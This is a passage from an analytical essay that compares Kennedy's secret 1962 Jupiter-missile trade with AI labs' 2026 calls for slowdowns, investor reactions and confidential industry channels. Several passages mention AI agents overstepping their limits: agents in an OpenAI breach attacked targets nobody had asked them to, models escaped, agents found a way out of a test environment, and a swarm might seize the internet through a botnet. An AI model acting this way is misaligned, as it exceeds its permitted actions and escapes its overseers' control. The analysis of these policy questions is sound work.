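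Khrushchev told Novotný one clear falsehood, that Moscow had simply backed down over Turkey because Kennedy would have needed to consult NATO and there was no time. In fact, Khrushchev had written to Kennedy two days earlier about the promise to remove the Jupiters, and Robert Kennedy returned that letter to Dobrynin on the day Khrushchev spoke to Novotný. Three Presidium members who had attended the session on Dobrynin's report, Frol Kozlov, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were with Khrushchev at the talks. Khrushchev was keeping Kennedy's secret from one of his closest allies, so his silence about the Jupiters doesn't show that they meant nothing to him.

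### The plan for a public trade

In March 1987 several of Kennedy's former advisers met scholars in the Florida Keys, where Bundy read out a letter from Rusk. The letter described something that, by Rusk's account, only he and the president had known about.

Rusk wrote that on the night of 27 October, Kennedy prepared for the private offer to fail. He told Rusk to contact Andrew Cordier, a Columbia University dean and former senior UN official. Cordier was to be ready to urge U Thant to publicly propose trading the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Kennedy could then accept the trade without appearing to have proposed it. Khrushchev's broadcast the next morning made the plan unnecessary.

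Bernstein could not determine from the documents available in 1980 whether Kennedy would have yielded or invaded if Khrushchev had insisted on a public pledge. Rusk's letter settles the question if he was right. A contributor to History News Network writes that Kennedy "eagerly pursued" the fallback. But Rusk described the plan more than 24 years later, when Kennedy was dead. Blanton acknowledges in a note for the Cold War International History Project that Philip Zelikow and Ernest May, who edited transcripts of Kennedy's recordings, have expressed doubts about it.

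The recordings do show that Kennedy was thinking along these lines. On 27 October he told his advisers that he could hardly justify the bloodshed of an invasion if he could have removed the missiles by "making a deal on the same missiles in Turkey". If that became part of the record, he added, "then you don't have a very good war". Still, the plan committed him to very little, because Cordier was only to stand ready and Kennedy could have changed his mind before giving the signal.

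So Kennedy might well have made the trade openly if the only alternative had been war, and secrecy mainly made it quicker and less politically damaging for him. Even the fallback was designed to make the concession look better, since agreeing to a UN request is easier to defend than giving in to a Soviet demand. Rival AI labs could similarly have a neutral body openly propose a slowdown that each was privately willing to accept.

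### What officials told allies and Congress

The denials began on the day the crisis ended. On 28 October President Kennedy telephoned former presidents Dwight Eisenhower, Harry Truman and Herbert Hoover and told them that he had made no such trade, according to Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Rusk cabled denials to American ambassadors. He and McNamara told Congress that there had been no deal, though Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, among others, did not believe it. Bundy later offered only a limited defense, writing that "in the narrowest sense what we said was usually true".

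When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, raised the possibility of a trade in January 1963, both Kennedy and McNamara denied there had been one, Portside reports from Fanfani's diary. Italy's president, Antonio Segni, was annoyed that the Americans had decided during the crisis to remove the missiles and had waited three months to tell his government. The Italian defense minister, Giulio Andreotti, called the withdrawal a "graphic step backward" for his country's part in nuclear deterrence. His Turkish counterpart worried that it would damage Turkey's confidence in the United States.

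An open withdrawal would also have caused some of this unhappiness. But because the trade was secret, Turkey and Italy had to bargain without knowing why Washington was in a hurry. Turkey might have asked for much more than early delivery of some fighter-bombers if its generals had known that Kennedy had promised the Soviets results within five months.

The secrecy may not have been needed to hold NATO together. The essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the Americans vastly exaggerated how disenchanted their allies would be. The British ambassador told Kennedy during the crisis that few people outside the United States would think the provocation serious enough to justify an air attack. Bundy warned Kennedy on 27 October that the allies would see a trade as selling them out, a view he called "irrational" and "crazy" but also "a terribly powerful fact". His concern had some basis,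 since the Turkish government had objected publicly. Nobody can say how much an open trade would have hurt the alliance, but the officials who kept the secret had every reason to think it would have hurt a lot.

### The attack on Adlai Stevenson

Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, had argued for trading the missiles from early in the crisis. Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) calls him the president's "most consequential" adviser. In early December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published the article by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett that started the story of the Trollope ploy. It quoted an unnamed "unadmiring official" who said that "Adlai wanted a Munich". The accusation was very damaging for an American politician in 1962, because Munich, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, had become shorthand for cowardly appeasement.

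The unadmiring official was probably President Kennedy. In letters that the National Security Archive published in 2022, Alsop and his editor, Clay Blair, discuss a page of the manuscript on which Kennedy had penciled in the remark. Blair wanted Alsop to reveal this in 1964, but Alsop refused, writing that he had sent the manuscript to Kennedy as a Christmas present and that it had "long since been reduced to ashes". Historians therefore can't check the handwriting, but Alsop's son told the historian Gregg Herken that he remembered his father saying Kennedy had added the words himself.

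So Kennedy seems to have publicly humiliated Stevenson for recommending a trade that Kennedy then secretly made. Only a few weeks earlier, General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, had told Kennedy that the blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich. Kennedy's aides called the charge against Stevenson "false and malicious", but making him a scapegoat helped hide the trade, because readers who believed that Stevenson had wanted one and Kennedy had refused were unlikely to suspect Kennedy of making one.

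### What Castro and Khrushchev lost

Castro learned about the settlement from the radio. Mikoyan flew to Havana in November to calm him down, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records one of their talks about why Moscow had negotiated without the Cubans. Garthoff (1995), in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that Mikoyan still kept the understanding about Turkey from Castro. His anger was therefore about being left out of the public bargain. Learning about the secret one would probably have made him angrier.

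Castro's quarrel with the Soviets made Cuba safer for its neighbors, though neither side had intended that. Blanton, drawing on a book by Mikoyan's son Sergo, describes a Soviet plan to leave short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba after the larger missiles had gone, and to train Cubans to use them. The Americans had not specifically asked for these weapons to be removed. But on 16 November Castro announced that his forces would fire on low-flying American planes, and Mikoyan came to think the Cuban leaders were too volatile to trust with nuclear weapons. On 22 November he told Castro that a Soviet law prohibited handing them over. No such law existed, so he cabled Moscow, practically urging his colleagues to pass one.

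During the crisis, the Americans tried to turn Castro against the Soviets. ExComm wrote a message warning him that Moscow was bargaining behind his back, and arranged for Brazil to deliver it as its own. The message arrived too late to matter, and Castro did not learn who had written it until a conference in 2002.

Castro's resentment lasted. In 1968 he gave a long secret speech to his comrades about how the Soviets had sold him out, and in 1992 he stayed up most of a night reading the Kennedy–Khrushchev letters. A Cuban official later proposed a toast to the mystery of whether Cuba had suffered more "from American aggression, or Soviet friendship".

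Khrushchev lost something different, the chance to present the concession publicly as a victory. On 27 October he had told his colleagues that removing the bases in Turkey would make the Soviet Union the winner. He then obtained a promise to remove the missiles there, but had to keep it secret. When he claimed victory to Novotný, he had to rely on the pledge not to invade Cuba. In December he defended himself before the Soviet parliament against Chinese and Albanian accusations that he had retreated. He called the settlement "a triumph of sanity", according to *Khrushchev Hits Communist China*, but he couldn't mention the promised removal of fifteen Jupiter missiles. Blanton writes that hard-liners in North Vietnam also saw Soviet weakness and decided to fight harder in the South.

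Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and popular histories often treat the crisis as a main cause. His son Sergei dismisses this as American mythology in *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (American Heritage, 2002). He is not a neutral witness, but the Presidium notes give some reason to doubt that the secrecy, at least, was a main cause. Brezhnev and Kosygin, who took over Khrushchev's two posts, had endorsed his decisions in October 1962 and heard Dobrynin's report, so they knew about the promise to remove the Jupiters. They may well have held the crisis against him, but colleagues who thought it reckless to send missiles to Cuba would hardly have forgiven him because of the Jupiters. At most, secrecy weakened him indirectly, by letting foreign communists and the wider Soviet public think he had got less than he had. By 1964 he had also failed in agriculture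 and fallen out with China.

### How the secret came out

Nine Americans knew about the promise, and Bundy wrote that, as far as he knew, none of them ever told anyone else. Chance also helped keep the secret. Literary Hub's *What We Still Don't Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that Kennedy's Republican opponent in 1964 would certainly have pursued the suspicion of a trade, but Kennedy was assassinated before the campaign began.

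The first public hint came in 1969, in Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*. It revealed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, but said he had refused any quid pro quo. In a volume of memoirs published in 1974, after his death, Khrushchev wrote that President Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba. Khrushchev called the pledge "symbolic", because the missiles were obsolete. Many scholars came to suspect a trade, but Bundy and Rusk kept insisting that Robert Kennedy had only passed on an informal assurance.

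American officials confirmed the trade only in January 1989, when veterans of the crisis met in Moscow. Dobrynin, citing his own cables, complained that Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* did not make the deal explicit. Sorensen, the book's uncredited editor, then admitted cutting the trade out of Kennedy's diaries. He said that when he edited them, it was still a secret "even on the American side", except for the few who had been in the president's office. Dobrynin's cable about the deal did not become public until 1994, when the Japanese broadcaster NHK obtained a copy.

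Historians had therefore spent two decades relying on a memoir altered by one of the few people who knew the truth. They also permanently lost evidence in 1974, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the recordings of their meetings destroyed, leaving only 31 pages of notes from the period of the crisis. Fifty years after the crisis, American censors were still deleting references to the Jupiters, although a State Department official had pointed out in 1961 that anyone driving past the Italian bases could see the missiles.

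### Did the hidden trade teach a false lesson?

Peter Kornbluh of the National Security Archive thinks the greatest harm came later. In a statement carried by Portside, he says the cover-up deprived a generation of scholars, policymakers "and even presidents" of a full understanding of how Kennedy and Khrushchev had avoided a nuclear war. Instead, they had Rusk's famous line about going "eyeball-to-eyeball" until the other fellow blinked, and the historian Arthur Schlesinger's praise for a "brilliantly controlled" performance. Blanton argues that American officials later misused the crisis as a model, from the "calibrated" escalation of the Vietnam War to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

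Lyndon Johnson is the best example for this argument. He had supported a trade in 1962, but Kennedy never told him that one had been made. As president, he escalated the war in Vietnam with the advice of McNamara, Bundy and Rusk, who all knew about the trade. If Bundy's account is right, they served Johnson for years without correcting his understanding of the missile crisis.

But the same men are also the best evidence against the argument. They knew exactly what Kennedy had conceded and still recommended a gradual increase in military pressure on North Vietnam, so ignorance of the trade wasn't what misled them. The argument is even weaker for Iraq. Sorensen had made his admission in 1989, and by 2002 anyone could read Dobrynin's cable in English, yet pundits and officials still cited the crisis in favor of a "credible threat of force". Apparently, people who want a precedent for toughness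 can find one in 1962 whether or not they know about the Jupiters.

The early 1980s are a more convincing case. McNamara and Bundy were alarmed by what they saw as President Ronald Reagan's taste for brinkmanship, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, and they warned the public that American nuclear superiority had not resolved the crisis. Their argument would have been much stronger if they had been willing to call the promise about Turkey a trade.

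The timing of Khrushchev's decision also complicates the idea that the lesson was false. *And after we've struck Cuba*, a London Review of Books review of Fursenko and Naftali's book, concludes that Khrushchev gave in once he was sure that Kennedy would remove the missiles one way or another. If he decided before he heard about the Jupiters, admirers of Kennedy's toughness are right that the secret concession did not make him retreat. But toughness was not enough, since Khrushchev also got the pledge not to invade Cuba, which was public from the start and which his colleagues had wanted since 25 October. The cover-up mainly distorted how people saw Kennedy, making him look much less willing to compromise than he had been.

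## What AI labs could concede and who would punish them for it

Kennedy gave up missiles he did not want, and he hid the trade because he feared how allies and voters would react. An AI lab might well be in the opposite position. Delaying a powerful model could be very expensive, but the public might welcome the delay, in which case the lab would gain little from secrecy. The events of 2026 allow a rough test. The heads of several labs called publicly for slower development, and at least two of them then slowed some of their labs' work.

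### What a lab could give up

| Concession | Main cost to the lab | Who would object | Could the lab do it quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a training run | Part of its lead | Investors; officials worried about China | Yes, outsiders rarely know when a run is due to start |
| Limit automated AI research | Speed in building the next model | Investors; some research staff | Yes |
| Hold back a release | Sales | Customers; investors | Partly, since customers would notice the gap but not the reason |
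| Share safety methods | A selling point with recruits and customers | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| Admit an incident | Reputation; stricter rules | Customers; legislators | Only by telling a rival and nobody else |

On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay to a training run. He called the delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival. It is about 23% of a six-month lead over a Chinese lab, or 12% of a twelve-month lead.

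A lab could lose even more by limiting automated research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that its AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. A lab that kept its newest model out of its own research would lose some of that speed.

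A lab that holds back a release loses sales at once, and its customers can go to a rival. In the summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Both companies were obeying orders, not conceding anything to their rivals. Still, Anthropic held the largest stock market listing on record in November, so an interruption of several weeks did it no obvious lasting harm.

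Labs could easily share safety methods, and Amodei says he wants rivals to copy Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. But a lab that shares a method gives up so little that a rival learns almost nothing about whether that lab would also agree to slow down.

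The main drawback of admitting an incident is publicity. After OpenAI disclosed the July breach, several outside experts told Fortune that it might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. Admitting what its agents had done therefore gave critics grounds to ask whether OpenAI was keeping that pledge. Politicians noticed too. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, cites escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models as a reason for mandatory rules.

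### The calls for a slowdown

On 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Several well-resourced labs in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes. Anthropic wrote that one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

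A lab would make this offer if it were in an assurance game, where each player will slow if it is confident that the others will, but so might a lab that intended to keep racing. The systems for verifying a pause did not exist, so nobody could accept the offer and hold Anthropic to it. The wording is closer to a forecast than a promise ("we expect that we would slow down"). By the end of November, Amodei was writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He may have meant a general halt rather than a brief and verified one, but a rival that had taken the June offer seriously would have had reason to ask whether it still held.

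The staff letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask any company to slow down, which was less than its publicity suggested. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", only the option to have one.

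In *Pacing the Frontier*, a user named akrolsmir (2026) copied the letter's list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei signed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. For at least two of the labs, the letter was therefore closer to a joint position of staff and management than to staff putting pressure on their bosses. However, 267 of the first signatories stayed anonymous, so some employees apparently thought that signing could harm them.

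Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second was that the agents in the OpenAI breach had behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

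His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, China above all.

The second step is a coordinated slowdown, in which several labs together delay or limit the development of stronger models. Amodei acknowledged that parts of it would be "legally challenging", a difficulty that comes from antitrust law. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without slowing its development, and Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. He also argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A lab that slows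 along with its rivals keeps its place in the race. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic would therefore give up very little unless other labs did the same.

Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favorably to the essay (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). OpenAI also committed to admitting embedded evaluators. Altman wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that safety measures were worth their significant costs (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). He also backs independent auditors and shared standards (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Such an endorsement commits a company to almost nothing, but it shows rivals that a proposal to slow down together would be considered.

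### Who objected

If the argument from 1962 applied to the labs, the executives who made these decisions should have suffered for them. Some people objected, but many complained that the labs were not slowing down enough.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. His chief scientist had signed the July letter, so there was disagreement within Meta as well as between companies. For Altman and Amodei, Zuckerberg's opposition was more a practical obstacle than a punishment, because a lab that stays out of an agreement can catch up while the others wait.

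In September, Bessent rejected a general halt, saying "we can't pause" because of China. Yet the same US administration had forced particular delays on Anthropic and OpenAI a few months earlier. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration issued later in September, advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems to have objected to falling behind China more than to any particular delay.

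Voters were moving the other way. A broad backlash against AI, data centers and Silicon Valley's political influence helped define the November midterm elections, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had already said that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority.

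The people angriest with Anthropic thought it was moving too fast. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and later resigned over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. Anthropic depends on recruiting such people, so it incurs an audience cost by racing, whereas Kennedy had no equivalent group demanding that he give up the Jupiters.

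### The charge of self-interest

Other critics doubted the motives behind the calls. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before its June offer. In September, Karpf similarly wrote that Amodei's company was winning the race, was preparing its listing and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but questioned whether the AI industry should police itself at all.

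These critics have a point about incentives. A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve the current ranking, so the leading lab has a selfish reason to propose one, as does a lab that is behind and expects to use the time to catch up. Rivals cannot learn much about a lab's motives from the proposal alone. They can learn more when a lab accepts a delay while others keep going, because a lab that cared only about its lead would avoid that.

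In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects on different grounds. Amodei argues that Anthropic pulls the industry toward better practices by being a careful company at the front, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then also racing toward superintelligence, and encourages other labs to do both. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes outside pressure leaves it little choice. A rival judging Anthropic's sincerity would have to work out which of these cases it was seeing.

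### What the labs did afterwards

OpenAI paused frontier training after the July breach and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company said it was also slowing the release of new models, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). It had already deactivated and encrypted the research model from the breach and restricted its own researchers' access to it, but it never intended to sell that model. The pause was a real sacrifice, though OpenAI was responding to its own accident and could hardly have avoided pausing.

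Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of willingness to slow, since Amodei said that no specific security incident had prompted it. His second essay, published on 30 November, and the reports on it describe several separate steps, which some headlines ran together:

- Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
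- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- It will try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.
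- It gave METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access as embedded evaluators.

The first four of these delay something, and the staff transfers take people away from building stronger models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the training delay leaves the company's current products unaffected. By 30 November the run had already missed its original start and Anthropic had restricted the internal model, so a lab can evidently slow down before it tells the public.

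Suppose the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks of a 26-week half-year. If Anthropic worked at twice last year's speed for the other 20 weeks, it would still make as much progress as it did in 40 weeks last year. This overstates the sacrifice, because other research continues during the delay. However, METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic is therefore still moving faster than it was in 2025, but slower than it could.

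Both companies also kept launching products. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models available to the public. These launches are consistent with the delays, because postponing a training run doesn't reduce the number of new models a lab can sell until some months later. Customers had therefore barely felt the slowdown by December.

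| Lab | What it said | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would expect to pause if others verifiably did (June); labs should slow together (September); the law should impose speed limits (November) | At least six weeks on its next training run; some launches; full internal use of one model; 14 days between a new model and its use in research |
| OpenAI | Pacing is worth its cost (September); labs should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (November) | Part of its frontier training, paused after the breach; a research model |

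Altman kept up his public calls in the autumn. He told the UN Security Council that developers should defer training a model unless they could make an "extremely strong" case for human control (EconoTimes, *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control*, 2026). On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on superintelligence. Altman said these limits could rise as people became more confident in safety measures (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the proposal is for the labs to agree on the limits, with safeguards before each increase. Nobody reported that OpenAI had matched Anthropic's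 six weeks.

Anthropic's steps resemble the small, announced, unilateral steps in Osgood's scheme. Amodei wrote that he wanted to show by example that responsible practices were possible. Osgood would have wanted steps that a rival could check more easily.

### How investors reacted

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to the Korean report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Investors do not seem to have punished the lab for announcing a slowdown.

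The delay may not have caused the rise, though. The shares had already gained about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay came out, and the Nasdaq rose 1.45% that Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) did not mention the delay and instead cited rumors that the company's November revenue had beaten expectations. The Korean report suggests that the safety measures increased trust in the company, but also that bargain hunters were buying shares that had fallen below their offer price the week before. On the same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have reminded investors how capable its models were.

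Amodei had published his essay before the shares opened about 7% higher, and more than half of the day's gain came after the opening. Traders who liked the delay could have bought at the opening, so the delay probably explains less than half of the gain, and possibly none of it. The safest conclusion is that any harm from the announcement was too small to outweigh the day's good news.

The stock market listing is a more useful test in some ways. Investors put $81 billion into Anthropic in November, five months after it offered to pause and two months after its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow. They had plenty of time to consider both statements. But METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace came out shortly before the listing, so investors may have believed the estimate and ignored the statements.

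The selection problem that makes audience costs hard to find in the history of crises also applies here. Labs choose which delays to announce, and a sensible lab will avoid any delay it expects investors to hate. The rise in Anthropic's shares is evidence that investors will tolerate a delay of six weeks, but they might react very differently to a delay of a year.

### Announcing a slowdown and carrying it out

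Labs appear to be punished more for slowing down alone than for announcing a slowdown. The best evidence is that in 2026 they called for much more restraint from everyone than they were willing to practice alone. Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying 14 days. If the announcement brought the larger penalty, labs would keep quiet and perhaps slow down a good deal in private.

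Their own explanations fit this. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage. The July letter blamed "intense competitive pressure". A lab would lose ground to rivals and lose customers even if nobody learned that it had slowed down on purpose. So the penalty seems to come mainly from carrying out a slowdown, although the evidence is still indirect, because the delays of 2026 have not yet made either company's next model visibly late.

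The case for secrecy is weaker if the audience does not mind the concession. In the earlier example of a leader choosing between a public and a private concession, secrecy made an unacceptable deal acceptable because the audience cost was 9. Suppose the audience cost is 0 and the other numbers stay the same. The public deal is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, while the private one is worth only 6 because it still carries a 20% chance of a penalty of 5 for concealment. The lab should therefore make the concession openly. If the loss from slowing down is 11 instead of 3, the lab should refuse both deals, because secrecy does not reduce that loss.

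The penalty for concealment may also be growing. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could reasonably complain, perhaps in court, if they learned that it had secretly promised a competitor to hold back its best product. Many of them might have accepted the delay if Anthropic had announced it and given a safety reason.

A lab would still have reason to hide some concessions. A promise to a rival could anger investors or officials who calmly accepted the six weeks as a delay the lab chose for itself. A very long delay might anger them too. The clearest case is admitting an incident that has not become public, because the harm to the lab depends mostly on who hears about it. A lab could avoid headlines and calls for new rules by privately warning its rivals that its agents had found a way out of a test environment. The rivals could then check their own systems, but legislators would not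 know there was a problem to regulate.

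## The confidential channels that labs and governments already have

A lab that wanted to warn its rivals privately could use existing channels. The leading American labs have held confidential talks about common safety standards, agreed to share information about threats, and tested each other's models. Governments have hotlines. As far as outsiders can tell, the labs have used their channels to share a good deal of information, but not to make any private concession as large as Kennedy's over Turkey.

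### Private talks on a standards body

In July 2026 Hassabis publicly proposed an American organization that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modeled it on FINRA, the private body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. He expected most of its funding to come from the AI industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

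Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then privately discussed the idea of a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* disclosed the talks on 13 September, citing people familiar with them, and said they had begun before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that CNN's sources also confirmed the talks.

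On 15 September OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though regulators were already signaling doubts about granting one. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared the labs to the aviation industry, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

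So the talks probably stayed secret for a month or two, while American officials did not confirm the trade over Turkey for 26 years. This doesn't show that labs are bad at keeping secrets, because nobody involved had much reason to guard these talks closely. OpenAI confirmed them within two days and seemed happy to take credit. Labs may also have held other talks that never leaked, and outsiders would have no way to count those.

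On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It adds that the White House then told the three labs to agree among themselves before the government did anything more. The talks are therefore weaker evidence of trust than they seem, because the labs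 had official encouragement to hold them.

By 李's account, the working group wanted SAFA to do four things:

- support testing by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US government's AI testing center, CAISI, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. The group had also not settled who would have to take part, though it did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Nobody had said what SAFA could do to a lab that broke its rules.

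A lab that accepted a common testing rule would give up some control over when it releases a model. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) suggested that the body could set checkpoints for developers to pass as their models became more powerful, which might slow them considerably. But this would be a shared rule that everyone could read. No one has reported that a lab used the talks to promise its rivals a delay, or that the labs discussed the timing of particular training runs.

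The talks may have increased distrust among companies that did not take part. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. If the three labs did want a coordinated slowdown, they would eventually need Meta to join, and starting with private talks that left it out could make that harder.

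By early December there was no report that SAFA, a private plan that did not include Meta, had launched, and the government had taken up part of its intended work through a public accord. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). On 3 December the administration and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the nonbinding accord (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

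### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs' standing channel is older. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws that people could exploit in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards
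- threats, such as attempts to break into a lab or manipulate its models
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale

Sharing is voluntary and takes place among the members. When the members signed, they did not include Musk's AI company or any Chinese lab.

The agreement offers limited legal protection, because companies can promise each other confidentiality in a contract but cannot exempt themselves from antitrust law. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson reports that the proposal was in a defense bill by September. The exemption would mostly protect warnings about outsiders. A lab whose own agents had escaped might be able to call this a cyberattack, but a lab with only a frightening test result might not be covered.

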